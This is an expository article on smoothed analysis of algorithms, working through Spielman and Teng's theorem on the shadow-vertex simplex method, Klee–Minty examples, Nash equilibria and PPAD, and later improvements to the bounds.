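# Smoothed analysis: from the simplex method to the computation of equilibria

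## Linear programs, games and three ways to measure running time

Smoothed analysis is a way to measure an algorithm's running time. An adversary chooses an input, a small random error changes it, and the measure is the expected running time on the changed input, for the adversary's worst choice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the idea in 2001 and set it out in full in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2008). They wanted to explain the success of the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 to solve linear programs. A linear program is the problem of getting the most out of limited resources when every relation is linear. Later researchers applied smoothed analysis to algorithms that compute equilibria, the stable outcomes of games and markets.

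The simplex method is fast in practice. Dantzig reported in 1963 that a program with m constraints, for m below 50, usually took fewer than 3m/2 steps and only rarely 3m, according to the University of Victoria's *CSC 445/545 Notes 1.6*. Koreček's lecture handout *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* reports that, over decades of later experience, the number of steps has grown roughly in proportion to the number of variables, and that fast commercial solvers still use the method. Yet in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs with d variables on which the simplex method visits 2^d points before it stops. For 40 variables and 40 constraints, Dantzig's figures suggest that a program usually takes fewer than 60 steps, while the Klee–Minty input takes about 1.1 trillion.

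### Linear programs and pivots

A linear program with d variables and n constraints has the form

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b.

Here x is the list of d unknowns, and c holds the d coefficients of the objective, the quantity to maximise. Each of the n rows of the matrix A, together with the matching entry of b, gives one linear inequality, which restricts x to one side of a flat boundary (a line when d is 2, a plane when d is 3). The points that satisfy all n inequalities form the feasible region. A vertex is a corner of this region, a feasible point at which d independent constraints are "tight", meaning they hold with equality. If the region has a vertex and the objective cannot increase without limit within the region, some vertex attains the maximum, so it is enough to search the vertices.

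The simplex method starts at one vertex and moves along an edge of the region to a neighbouring vertex where the objective is higher. In each move, called a pivot, one of the d tight constraints becomes slack and another becomes tight. The method stops when no edge leads upwards. Because the region is convex (it has no dents), the vertex it has reached is then the best point of the whole region. Often several edges lead upwards, and a pivot rule chooses among them. Dantzig's own rule increases the variable that raises the objective most per unit.

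A simplified Klee–Minty program from Kitahara and Mizuno (2011), in *Klee-Minty's LP and Upper Bounds for Dantzig's Simplex Method*, is small enough to follow by hand:

maximise x1 + x2 subject to x1 ≤ 1, 2x1 + x2 ≤ 3, x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0.

With d = 2 and n = 4, the feasible region is a quadrilateral with corners (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,3), where the objective equals 0, 1, 2 and 3. At (0,0), increasing either variable raises the objective at rate 1, and ties go to the variable with the lower index. So x1 increases until x1 ≤ 1 becomes tight, at (1,0). Now only increasing x2 improves the objective, and x2 increases until 2x1 + x2 ≤ 3 becomes tight, at (1,1). The method then moves along the line 2x1 + x2 = 3 to (0,3), since each unit decrease in x1 lets x2 increase by two, for a net gain of one. The method has made three pivots and visited every vertex. If it had increased x2 first, it would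 have reached (0,3) in one pivot.

We now add a third variable x3 ≥ 0, change the objective to x1 + x2 + x3, and add the constraint 2x1 + 2x2 + x3 ≤ 7. The rate of x3 is 1, no higher than the other available rates, so the tie-break keeps x3 at zero until x1 and x2 have completed their route to (0,3,0). Then x3 rises to 1 and the new constraint becomes tight. From then on, each unit taken off x1 + x2 lets x3 rise by two, so every move that used to raise the objective lowers it, and vice versa. The method therefore retraces the two-variable route backwards, from (0,3,1) through (1,1,3) and (1,0,5) to (0,0,7). It makes seven pivots in total, each raising the objective by exactly one. With a fourth variable, the method would again follow the old route forwards, make one pivot, and follow the old route backwards. Each new variable doubles the number of pivots and adds one, which gives 2^d − 1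 pivots in d dimensions.

The underlying shape is a cube with slightly tilted walls. *Large Shadows from Sparse Inequalities* (2013) defines it using a tilt delta between 0 and 1/2, with the constraints 0 ≤ x(1) ≤ 1 and, for every later variable, delta·x(j−1) ≤ x(j) ≤ 1 − delta·x(j−1). These 2d inequalities form d pairs, a lower and an upper wall for each variable. The two walls of a pair never touch, so each vertex lies on exactly one wall from each pair and can be named by a string of d zeros and ones. The program has 2^d vertices but takes only a few lines to write down.

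The cube is still an easy linear program. Hosseini (2026) points out in *U-Examples*, a survey of worst-case inputs in optimisation, that its optimum is next to the starting vertex and that a different pivot reaches it in one step. But researchers found exponential examples for essentially every deterministic pivot rule they examined, including the rule that always takes the largest improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a route of polynomial length along the edges always exists between any two vertices. On some feasible regions the shortest route between two vertices has more steps than any polynomial allows, so no method that only walks from vertex to vertex can run in polynomial time on every input, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

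Linear programming has had polynomial-time algorithms since 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan analysed the ellipsoid method, but that method has never competed with simplex in practice. Spielman and Teng asked why simplex does so well despite its bad worst-case guarantee.

### Worst case, average case and smoothed complexity

Write T(x) for the number of steps an algorithm takes on the input x. Theorists have three standard ways to turn all these numbers into one figure for inputs of a given size:

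- the worst-case complexity is the maximum of T(x) over all x;
- the average-case complexity is the expectation E[T(r)], where r is a random input from some fixed distribution;
- the smoothed complexity is the maximum over x of E[T(x + sigma·g)], where g is a vector of independent random errors, usually standard Gaussian ones.

In the formula for smoothed complexity, x is the base instance, the input the adversary chooses before noise is added, and sigma is the noise size. An error of 0.01 matters little when entries are in the thousands, so Spielman and Teng measure the noise relative to the size of the base instance. Below, inputs are normalised to about 1. The adversary knows sigma and the algorithm but not the errors. An algorithm runs in smoothed polynomial time if its smoothed complexity stays below some polynomial in the input size and 1/sigma. The bound may grow with 1/sigma because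 very small noise can't be expected to help much. As sigma goes to 0, smoothed complexity becomes worst-case complexity, and when sigma is so large that the base instance hardly matters, it becomes an average over random inputs.

Suppose a procedure reads one number between 0 and 1 and finishes in 10 steps, except on a bad interval of length 10^-6, where it takes 10^6 steps. Inputs that noise pushes slightly outside the range also take 10 steps. The worst case is 10^6 steps. For an input chosen uniformly at random from the range, the bad interval adds 10^6 × 10^-6 = 1 expected step, so the average is about 11 steps.

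To compute the smoothed cost, let the noise be uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. The adversary does best by putting the base instance in the middle of the bad interval. The noise then spreads the input over a window of width 0.02, and the bad interval covers one part in 20,000 of that window. The expected cost is about 10 + 10^6/20,000 = 60. With noise between −0.001 and 0.001, the window is ten times narrower, so the input is ten times as likely to stay in the bad interval and the expected cost is about 510. In general, noise between −sigma and sigma gives an expected cost of about 10 + 1/(2·sigma), as long as the window is wider than the bad interval.

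If the bad interval is instead 0.1 wide, an adversary can aim at its centre. Noise of size 0.01 then never moves the input out of the interval, so the smoothed running time is the full 10^6. Even noise of size 0.1 moves it out only half the time. Smoothing removes the effect of bad inputs only when they are rare in their own neighbourhood.

Bad inputs can also be rare overall but clustered. For example, a thousand bad intervals, each 10^-6 wide, might be spaced evenly through a stretch of length 0.01. They occupy a thousandth of the whole range, so the average running time is only about 1,010. But one point in ten inside the stretch is bad, so the expected running time there stays at about 100,000 even after noise of size 0.001.

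| Measure | One bad interval, 10^-6 wide | One bad interval, 0.1 wide | 1,000 narrow intervals, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average case | 11 | 100,009 | 1,010 |
| Smoothed, sigma = 0.01 | 60 | 1,000,000 | 50,010 |
| Smoothed, sigma = 0.001 | 510 | 1,000,000 | 100,009 |

A single bad input determines each figure in the worst-case row, however unusual that input is. A worst-case bound is an excellent guarantee but a poor prediction of the running time on an ordinary input. Klee and Minty's cube shows that the simplex method has no good guarantee under Dantzig's rule, but it does not show how likely a user is to meet a similar input.

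Average-case running time depends on the distribution of inputs, and nobody knows the distribution of real problems. Karl Heinz Borgwardt proved around 1980 that a version of the simplex method runs in expected polynomial time when the constraints come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction. Stephen Smale and others proved related results. Spielman and Teng considered these theorems real achievements but doubted that they explained much, since a factory's planning problem looks nothing like a table of Gaussian random numbers. They cite the mathematician Alan Edelman, who warned against confusing a random matrix with "any old matrix". Large random matrices are special, with properties that can be predicted almost with certainty. The clustered column of the table shows the second weakness. Noise of size sigma moves an input of N numbers by a distance of about sigma times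 the square root of N, and the ball of that radius around the input contains an exponentially small share of the probability in an average-case analysis. Every input in the ball could be slow with little effect on the average.

Smoothed complexity closes that gap by looking at every neighbourhood separately. In a survey also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng compare it to plotting the running time as a landscape over all inputs, blurring the landscape with a small Gaussian, and measuring the highest remaining peak. Blurring removes a tall peak only if the peak is thin enough. In the toy example, a bad interval of width w and running time H contributes about Hw/(2·sigma) to the average, so if H grows like 2^d, w has to shrink about as fast as 2^-d. Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity, which means that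 its exponentially slow inputs are that rare around every base instance. In an interview, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman recalled that the known bad examples were hard to construct and looked odd even in three dimensions. Teng said that nobody could build one while wearing boxing gloves.

Smoothed running time is an expectation, so a slow run remains possible, though a low expectation limits how often one occurs. If the expected running time is 60 steps, a run of 6,000 or more has probability at most 1 in 100. A more serious limitation is that smoothed analysis assumes the input is noisy. Measured quantities such as yields and travel times do carry errors in their last digits, but a coefficient that is exactly zero because a product uses none of some material does not. The algorithm also solves the perturbed problem, which may have a different answer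 from the original. Spielman mentions in the interview that people asked him early on whether one could solve linear programs faster by adding noise on purpose. He said no, because on the bad instances a small perturbation changes the answer a great deal. This is a small loss if the data were already that uncertain, but a smoothed bound for the perturbed problem does not provide the exact answer to the original.

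### Bimatrix games and equilibria

For decades, research on computing equilibria ran parallel to research on linear programming. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games uses pivoting, resembles the simplex method and also takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. They report that the question audiences asked most often at talks on smoothed analysis was whether the algorithm's smoothed complexity is polynomial.

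A bimatrix game has two players who act at the same time. Let each have n actions. When the row player takes action i and the column player action j, the row player receives the entry a(i,j) of a matrix A and the column player the entry b(i,j) of a matrix B. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, and the actions with positive probability form its support. If the players use mixed strategies x and y, their expected payoffs are x·Ay and x·By. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by deviating alone:

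x·Ay ≥ x'·Ay for every x', and x·By ≥ x·By' for every y'.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so A has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and B = −A. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would do better by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. Every action then earns each player 0 on average, so neither can do better by changing strategy.

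In an epsilon-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than epsilon by deviating. Suppose both players show heads with probability 0.55. The row player's expected payoff is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Always showing heads would earn 0.1, a gain of 0.09. The column player's expected payoff is −0.01, and always showing tails would earn 0.1, a gain of 0.11. The pair is therefore a 0.11-approximate equilibrium. If both always show heads, the column player can gain 2 by switching, the largest gain possible with payoffs between −1 and 1. Doubling all payoffs would double these gains, so epsilon is meaningful only when payoffs have a fixed scale. Chen and colleagues normalise them to lie between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1.

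Once the two supports of an equilibrium are known, a linear program can find the probabilities. All actions in a player's support must earn the same, no action outside it may earn more, and the probabilities must add up to 1, and these conditions are all linear. In matching pennies both supports contain both actions, and equal earnings force each player to choose each action with probability 1/2. Finding the supports is the hard part, because with 20 actions per player there are about 1.1 trillion pairs to try. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies avoid this search because a single linear program solves them, but no such shortcut exists for general bimatrix games.

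### PPAD and RP

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium. This makes the difficulty of finding one awkward to classify, because the theory of NP-completeness deals with questions whose answer may be no, and the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. In 1991 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class called PPAD for search problems of this kind, centred on a problem called End-of-Line.

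In this problem there is one point for every string of k bits, with arrows between some of the points. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The input describes the arrows by a small circuit that, for any string, computes the string before it and the string after it, or reports if either is missing. The string of all zeros has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another point that has exactly one arrow.

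Such a point must exist. The path from the all-zeros string can never return to a point it has visited, because the start has no incoming arrow and every other point on the path already has its only one. Since there are finitely many points, the path must stop somewhere. With k = 3, for example, the arrows might form two paths, 000 → 111 → 010 and 100 → 001, and a loop between 011 and 110, with no arrows at 101. The valid answers are then 010, 100 and 001. The number of valid answers is always odd, because each path has two ends and one of these ends, the all-zeros string, is given. PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument, directed".

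Following the path solves the problem but may take close to 2^k steps. When k = 100, that is about 10^30 steps, even though the circuit might fit on a page. A fast algorithm would have to use information in the circuit to avoid following the path. For the related task of finding fixed points of a function (points that the function maps to themselves), Chen and colleagues cite a 1989 proof that an algorithm able only to evaluate the function, without examining its description, needs exponentially many evaluations.

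PPAD contains every search problem that one can translate into End-of-Line in polynomial time, in such a way that an answer to the End-of-Line instance translates back into an answer to the original. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game is in PPAD, essentially because the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows the kind of path that End-of-Line describes. Chen and colleagues proved that this problem is also PPAD-complete, meaning that every other problem in PPAD translates into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding these equilibria would therefore yield one for every problem in the class, including the approximate computation of fixed points, which researchers had tried for decades to solve efficiently.

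This does not prove that equilibria are hard to compute. Nobody has shown that PPAD contains a problem without a polynomial-time algorithm, and doing so would also prove that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, every search problem whose answers are easy to check, including End-of-Line, would be easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he does not expect AI to solve it quickly. Hardness results for equilibria therefore take the form "there is no fast algorithm unless PPAD is contained in P".

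Results that involve randomness refer to the class RP instead. For search problems, RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, where the algorithm may fail to find a solution but never gives a false one. Repeating the algorithm makes failure unlikely, since one that succeeds half the time has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing 20 times in a row. Randomness matters here because an algorithm can add random noise to its own input, which makes it a randomised algorithm. Every problem in P is also in RP, so assuming that PPAD is not contained in RP is somewhat stronger than assuming that it is not contained in P.

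## Spielman and Teng's theorem on the simplex method

Spielman and Teng's theorem, which launched smoothed analysis, concerns linear programs in the form used above, with d variables and n constraints. They presented it at a conference in Crete in July 2001 and published the full 79-page proof in the *Journal of the ACM* in May 2004.

The adversary chooses a base instance, which consists of a matrix A, a right-hand side b and an objective c. Every entry of A and b then receives an independent Gaussian error with mean 0, while c stays unchanged. Each of the n constraints gives a vector made up of its d coefficients and its entry of b, and the standard deviation of the errors is sigma times the length of the longest of these vectors.

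The theorem bounds the number of pivots that one version of the simplex method, based on the shadow vertex rule, needs for the perturbed program. There is a polynomial P and a constant sigma0 such that, for all n > d ≥ 3, every base instance and every sigma above 0,

expected number of pivots ≤ P(d, n, 1/min(sigma, sigma0)).

The expectation averages over the errors and some random choices the algorithm makes. The same P and sigma0 work for every base instance.

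The theorem does not spell out P. Dadush and Huiberts (2017), in *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, give its size, without logarithmic factors, as

d^55 · n^86 · sigma^-30 + d^70 · n^86.

For 10 variables, 20 constraints and a sigma of 0.01, the polynomial comes to about 10^227. A much cruder argument gives a far smaller bound. The algorithm never returns to a set of tight constraints within a walk, so it makes at most 352,718 pivots on any program of this size. When n is 2d and sigma is 0.01, the polynomial drops below the crude count only at around 800 variables, even ignoring its constants. Spielman and Teng's achievement in 2001 was to prove that some polynomial bound holds. They called theirs "quite large" and said that they had not tried to reduce the exponents, which later work brought down to single digits.

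### The shadow vertex rule

Gass and Saaty described the pivot rule behind the theorem in 1955, and Borgwardt later gave it its name. The rule needs a starting vertex and an objective t that this vertex maximises. It then changes the objective gradually from t to c:

q(λ) = (1 − λ)·t + λ·c, with λ going from 0 to 1.

At λ = 0 the starting vertex is optimal. It stays optimal as λ grows until a neighbouring vertex ties with it. The method pivots to that neighbour and keeps raising λ until the next tie. When λ reaches 1, the current vertex maximises the real objective c. If the current vertex stops being optimal and no neighbour becomes optimal, the objective can increase without limit, and the method reports this.

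The value of q(λ) at a point x depends only on t·x and c·x, so one can plot every feasible point in the plane at (t·x, c·x). The plotted points fill a polygon, which is a two-dimensional shadow of the feasible region. The vertex that maximises q(λ) is plotted at a corner of this polygon, and as λ grows the optimum moves along the boundary from one corner to the next. The method therefore makes fewer pivots than the shadow has corners.

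A tilted cube of the kind introduced earlier can have a shadow with as many corners as the cube has vertices. With three variables and a tilt of 1/3, the constraints are

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, x1/3 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 − x1/3, x2/3 ≤ x3 ≤ 1 − x2/3.

Suppose we want to maximise x3. The optimum is (0, 0, 1), and the walk starts at the neighbouring vertex (0, 0, 0). Let c = 9·x3, where the factor 9 keeps the numbers whole and does not affect the optimum. Let t = x1 + 6·x2 − 36·x3, which is 0 at the start and negative at the other seven vertices. Every q(λ) is a combination of u = x1 + 6·x2 and v = 9·x3, so u and v can be the coordinates of the plot.

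| Value of λ at which the vertex becomes optimal | Vertex (x1, x2, x3) | Position in the shadow (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1/2 | (1, 1/3, 1/9) | (3, 1) |
| 2/3 | (1, 2/3, 2/9) | (5, 2) |
| 3/4 | (0, 1, 1/3) | (6, 3) |
| 4/5 | (0, 1, 2/3) | (6, 6) |
| 5/6 | (1, 2/3, 7/9) | (5, 7) |
| 6/7 | (1, 1/3, 8/9) | (3, 8) |
| 7/8 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 9) |

At λ = 1/2, for example, q is proportional to x1 + 6·x2 − 27·x3, which is 0 both at the origin and at (1, 1/3, 1/9), so the method pivots at that value of λ. The eight positions form a convex octagon. Its lower edges have slopes 1/3, 1/2 and 1, followed by a vertical edge, and the upper edges mirror the lower ones. All eight vertices of the cube are therefore corners of the shadow, so the method makes seven pivots to reach a vertex one pivot away from its start. Without the tilt, the same plot would be a rectangle with four corners.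 In 1983 Goldfarb published examples on which the shadow vertex rule takes exponentially many steps.

The turns at the corners of a convex polygon add up to 360 degrees, so in a shadow with 2^40 corners the average turn is about 3 × 10^-10 degrees, and most corners are almost flat. An error in the third digit of the data should destroy them, and the proof confirms this.

### Random programs before smoothed analysis

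Borgwardt had already used the shadow in his average-case theorem, mentioned earlier, which was about this same pivot rule. He set every entry of b to 1 and drew the rows of A independently from his symmetric distribution. Dadush and Huiberts list his bounds on the expected number of corners of the shadow. Up to constant factors, the bound is d^2 · n^(1/(d−1)) when the rows are uniform on a sphere, and d^1.5 · √(log n) when they are Gaussian and n is very large compared with d. To get a complete algorithm, he first solved the program with all but two of the variables held at zero, then released the others one at a time, using one shadow walk for each.

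Smale independently analysed a method that changes the objective and the right-hand side at the same time, so it needs no separate search for a starting vertex. Megiddo later showed that the method's expected number of steps depends only on the smaller of d and n, though his bound is exponential in the smaller of the two.

Haimovich and Adler independently used a different kind of randomness, letting the data be arbitrary and tossing a fair coin to decide whether each inequality reads ≤ or ≥. The expected number of steps from the vertex that minimises the objective to the one that maximises it is then linear, whatever the data. Neither result included a method for finding the starting vertex. Todd; Adler and Megiddo; and Adler, Karp and Shamir gave complete algorithms that take an expected quadratic number of steps.

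Spielman and Teng regarded the coin-flipping model as a precursor of theirs, since it also takes the worst case over one part of the input and averages over another. But reversing an inequality is a drastic change, and most of the resulting programs have no solution. With 10 variables and 60 inequalities, there are 2^60 ways to choose the directions, while the 60 boundaries divide the space into at most about 93 billion regions, so fewer than one choice in ten million leaves any feasible point.

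The smoothed model keeps Borgwardt's pivot rule but drops his assumption about where the rows lie. If the adversary sets every row of A to zero, the perturbed rows have the same distribution as in the Gaussian case of Borgwardt's model. Otherwise, each row is Gaussian around a point the adversary chose, and the distribution no longer has the symmetry Borgwardt relied on.

### The dual picture

The core of the proof bounds the expected number of corners of the shadow in a special case, where every entry of b is 1, the base rows have length at most 1, and t and c are fixed before the noise is added.

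Borgwardt had turned this into a question about points. Treat the n rows a1, …, an of the matrix as points in d-dimensional space and take their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. Suppose that d constraints are tight at a vertex x. Their rows satisfy ai·x = 1, while every other row satisfies aj·x ≤ 1. The points y with y·x = 1 form a hyperplane, so the d tight rows lie on it and no row lies beyond it from the origin. The tight rows are therefore the corners of a facet, one of the flat faces of the hull. The vertex x maximises an objective q exactly when q is a sum of the tight rows with non-negative weights, which means that the ray from the origin in the direction q passes through that facet.

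For example, the square with −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 has constraint rows (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and their convex hull is a diamond. A ray from the origin in the direction (2,1) leaves the diamond through the side between (1,0) and (0,1). The tight constraints are therefore x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, so the optimum for the objective 2·x1 + x2 is the corner (1,1).

As the shadow vertex rule tilts the objective from t to c, the ray turns within the plane that contains t and c. Each time it crosses from one facet to another, the method makes a pivot. The plane cuts the hull in a polygon with one edge for each facet that it crosses, so it is enough to count the edges of this polygon. Spielman and Teng proved that, for d ≥ 3, their expected number is at most

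58,888,678 · n · d^3 / min(sigma, 1/(3·√(d·ln n)))^6.

For small sigma, the bound grows like n · d^3 · sigma^-6. Above the threshold 1/(3·√(d·ln n)), extra noise no longer lowers it.

### Why noise prevents very short edges

The edges of the polygon together span at most 360 degrees as seen from the origin, so a polygon with a huge number of edges must have many that span tiny angles. We can count the edges by placing m equally spaced directions around the circle and counting the neighbouring pairs whose two directions pass through different facets. For large enough m, this count equals the number of edges.

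Two neighbouring directions are an angle of 2π/m apart, so they can pass through different facets only if the first lies within 2π/m of its facet's boundary. Suppose that, for any fixed direction, the probability of lying within an angle θ of the boundary is at most K·θ. The expected number of neighbouring pairs that pass through different facets is then at most m × K × 2π/m = 2πK, however large m is. If the probability shrank only like √θ, the sum would grow with m and give no bound. Spielman and Teng obtained K = 9,372,424 · n · d^3 / sigma^6, and 2πK is the shadow bound.

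To estimate K, fix a direction q. The noise decides which d rows form the facet in that direction, and there can be so many candidates that adding up a separate failure probability for each would make the bound useless. But the ray in direction q passes through at most one facet, so the probabilities that each candidate is the right one add up to at most 1. It is therefore enough to show that, given that a particular candidate is the right one, the ray is unlikely to pass close to the facet's boundary. The facet has d sides, and allowing for each of them multiplies the bound by d.

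The angle between the ray and a side of the facet can be tiny for two reasons. The ray may leave the hull at a point close to that side, or it may graze the facet at such a flat angle that even a long distance along the facet looks short from the origin. Spielman and Teng showed that the angle is at least the distance from the exit point to the side, times the sine of the angle at which the ray meets the facet, divided by about 7.7. They then proved three estimates, in which r is any small number:

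- the facet is thin, meaning that a given corner is within r of the opposite side, with probability at most (5.9·d·r/sigma^2)^3;
- the exit point's distance from that side is less than a fraction r of the corner's distance, with probability at most 75·d·r/sigma^2;
- the sine of the angle at which the ray meets the facet is below r with probability at most (340·n·r/sigma^2)^2.

All three estimates rely on the smoothness of the Gaussian distribution. At a distance of about 1 from its centre, the density changes only by a constant factor over a distance of about sigma^2, so positions much closer together than that are almost equally likely. In the first two estimates, d points move together, which reduces this scale to sigma^2/d. In the third, all the other rows must also stay on the origin's side of the facet while it tilts, and the scale becomes sigma^2/n.

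The powers 3 and 2 come from a change of coordinates. Spielman and Teng described the d points by the flat sheet through them and their positions on that sheet, rather than one by one. A classical formula of Blaschke for converting the probabilities introduces one factor proportional to the facet's volume and another proportional to the sine of the ray's angle. These factors make thin or grazing facets even rarer than smoothness alone would.

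A product of the three quantities is small only if at least one of them is. Because two of the estimates shrink faster than r, the probability that the product is below r still shrinks in proportion to r. Each estimate contributes 1/sigma^2, which gives sigma^-6. The first two contribute a factor d each, the choice of side adds another d, and the third estimate supplies the n. (Multiplying the constants as stated gives a figure about 1.95 times larger than the printed one, because the last line of the calculation drops a factor e^(2/3). Nothing else depends on it.)

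All this assumes that the noise leaves every row within distance 2 of the origin. The assumption fails with probability at most n^(1−2.9d). Even then the shadow has fewer than n^d corners, because there are fewer than n^d ways to choose d of the n constraints, so these cases add less than one corner to the expected number. The rest of the proof repeatedly uses the same argument to ignore events whose probability, multiplied by the largest possible number of corners, is less than one.

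### Finding a starting vertex

The shadow bound does not by itself bound an algorithm's running time, because the walk must start at a vertex of the feasible region, and in general none is known in advance. If b has negative entries, the origin violates some constraints, and the program may have no feasible point. Simplex implementations therefore begin with a phase that finds a vertex or shows that none exists.

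This phase creates a new difficulty for smoothed analysis. The shadow bound holds for a plane fixed before the noise is added, but every vertex of the perturbed region depends on the noise, and so does any objective t that the vertex maximises. The plane through t and c therefore also depends on the noise. A perturbed region could have small shadows in almost every plane and a very large one in the plane that the algorithm selects.

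Spielman and Teng's algorithm solves the program in two phases. It first draws 3·n·d·ln n random sets of d constraints. For each set it computes the smallest singular value of the d rows, which measures how far they are from being linearly dependent, and it keeps the set with the largest value. If the rows were nearly dependent, their boundaries might meet only at a very remote point.

It then replaces b with an artificial right-hand side b'. The d chosen constraints get the value M, a power of two between four and eight times the length of the longest constraint vector. All the others get the larger value √d·M^2/(4κ), where κ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of chosen rows, rounded down to a power of two. This value is large enough that the point where the chosen constraints are tight satisfies all the others. That point is therefore a known vertex of the artificial program,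 and it is optimal for any objective that is a sum of the chosen rows with positive weights. The algorithm sets t to such a sum with random weights and follows the shadow from t to c.

The second phase turns the artificial program back into the original one. It adds a variable x0 between −1 and 1 and uses the right-hand side

((1 + x0)/2)·b + ((1 − x0)/2)·b'.

This program is the artificial program at x0 = −1 and the original at x0 = 1. The algorithm starts from the solution of the artificial program and follows a second shadow towards the objective of maximizing x0. If x0 cannot reach 1, the original program has no feasible point. If x0 reaches 1, the walk ends at the optimum for c, because the objective in the last part of the walk puts so much weight on x0 that c matters only between points with the same x0.

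To deal with the correlation, the proof splits the noise into two independent Gaussian errors, a large one added first and a much smaller one added second. This doesn't change the model, because the sum of two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian. After the large error, the chosen rows are very likely to be far from linearly dependent, so the small error barely moves the plane. Averaged over the random weights, the expected shadow size is at most one more than six times what it would be if the plane had been fixed before the small error was added. The shadow bound applies to that fixed plane, with the small error as the only noise.

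M and κ also depend on the noise, so they are rounded to powers of two. This leaves only two likely values of M and about 9·log2(n·d/sigma) likely values of κ, and the bounds for all of them can be added up. In the second phase, the rows in the dual picture are divided by right-hand sides that are themselves random, so they are no longer Gaussian. Spielman and Teng showed that in almost every small region the rows' density is at most about e times that of a suitable Gaussian, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

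Most of the large exponents come from this search for a vertex. In the first phase, the noise left for the shadow bound is only about sigma^4/(d^8.5 · n^14). The shadow bound depends on the inverse sixth power of the noise, which gives sigma^-24 · d^51 · n^84. Its own factor n·d^3 and the roughly n·d candidate sets raise this to sigma^-24 · d^55 · n^86. In the second phase, the usable noise shrinks like sigma^5, which contributes sigma^-30. Taking the larger exponent for each quantity gives d^55 · n^86 · sigma^-30. The bound's other term, d^70 · n^86, is this expression at sigma = 1/√d, because large noise stops helping. Vershynin's *Beyond Hirsch Conjecture* later simplified the first phase by adding a random vertex to the feasible region, which makes the walk almost independent of the noise.

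### What the theorem explains

Spielman and Teng argued that noise of polynomially small size "roughly corresponds to the notion of imprecision in low-order digits". For data of size about 1, a sigma of 0.001 represents uncertainty in the third decimal place. If a planner's figures are that uncertain, the theorem applies to the linear program the planner solves, and the simplex method runs slowly only if the uncertain digits happen to take unlucky values.

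The theorem also addresses the complaint that random linear programs may not resemble those solved in practice. The same polynomial bound holds for small random perturbations of any linear program, including a factory's own, so nobody has to decide what a typical program looks like. The result still assumes a particular model of the errors, and the main objection to it became that this model turns exact zeros into nonzero numbers.

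The theorem also covers only one pivot rule, the shadow vertex rule, which is not the one that commercial solvers prefer. Spielman and Teng thought that a good bound for one rule made similar bounds for others plausible, but they had no proof. The shadow vertex rule is unusually easy to analyse because one can tell whether a vertex is on the route without following it, by checking whether the vertex maximises some combination of t and c. Under most other rules, one can find the next vertex only by carrying out all the earlier pivots, each of which has already used some of the randomness.

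Later work on other problems adopted the theorem's set-up, in which an adversary chooses the base instance, the errors are independent and the bound is polynomial in 1/sigma. Because the errors are independent, the proof can vary a few rows while keeping the others fixed.

Spielman and Teng considered requiring the bound to grow only polynomially in log(1/sigma), but rejected this stricter condition. If the entries of a linear program have a limited number of digits, one can recover the exact answer even after adding sufficiently small noise, and log(1/sigma) is then only polynomial in the number of digits. An algorithm that satisfied the stricter condition would therefore yield a polynomial-time algorithm for the worst case, and smoothed analysis would add little. In addition, the known exponential examples for pivot rules with d variables still take about 2^d steps under noise of size about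 2^-d, so the bound has to grow at least like some power of 1/sigma.

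## Simplex bounds from 2005 to 2025 and the least possible dependence on noise

Between 2005 and 2025, five papers lowered the exponent of 1/sigma in the bound on the number of pivots from Spielman and Teng's 30 to 1/2, mostly by finding better ways to count the edges of a randomly perturbed polygon.

In the dual picture described above, the plane through t and c cuts a polygon from the convex hull of the n constraint rows. We call this polygon the slice, and its number of edges bounds the number of pivots.

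### Counting by angle

Spielman and Teng counted the slice's edges by estimating how often two neighbouring rays from the origin leave it through different edges. Deshpande and Spielman (2005), in *Improved smoothed analysis of the shadow vertex simplex method*, counted its corners by estimating how often different corners lie furthest out in two neighbouring directions. A polygon has as many corners as edges, so either count gives the same number. Counting corners reduced the factor sigma^-6 in the bound to sigma^-2 but increased the factor n to n^2.

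Spielman and Teng's factor n came from rays that meet a facet at a very flat angle. In 2009 Vershynin removed it by using rays from three well-spaced points in the plane. For any given edge, the rays from at least one of these points meet it at an angle that is not too flat. His bound on the number of edges, d^3·sigma^-4 + d^5·(log n)^2, depends on n only through a logarithm. Going from a thousand constraints to a million multiplies (log n)^2 by 4 but multiplies the n^86 in Spielman and Teng's bound by 10^258.

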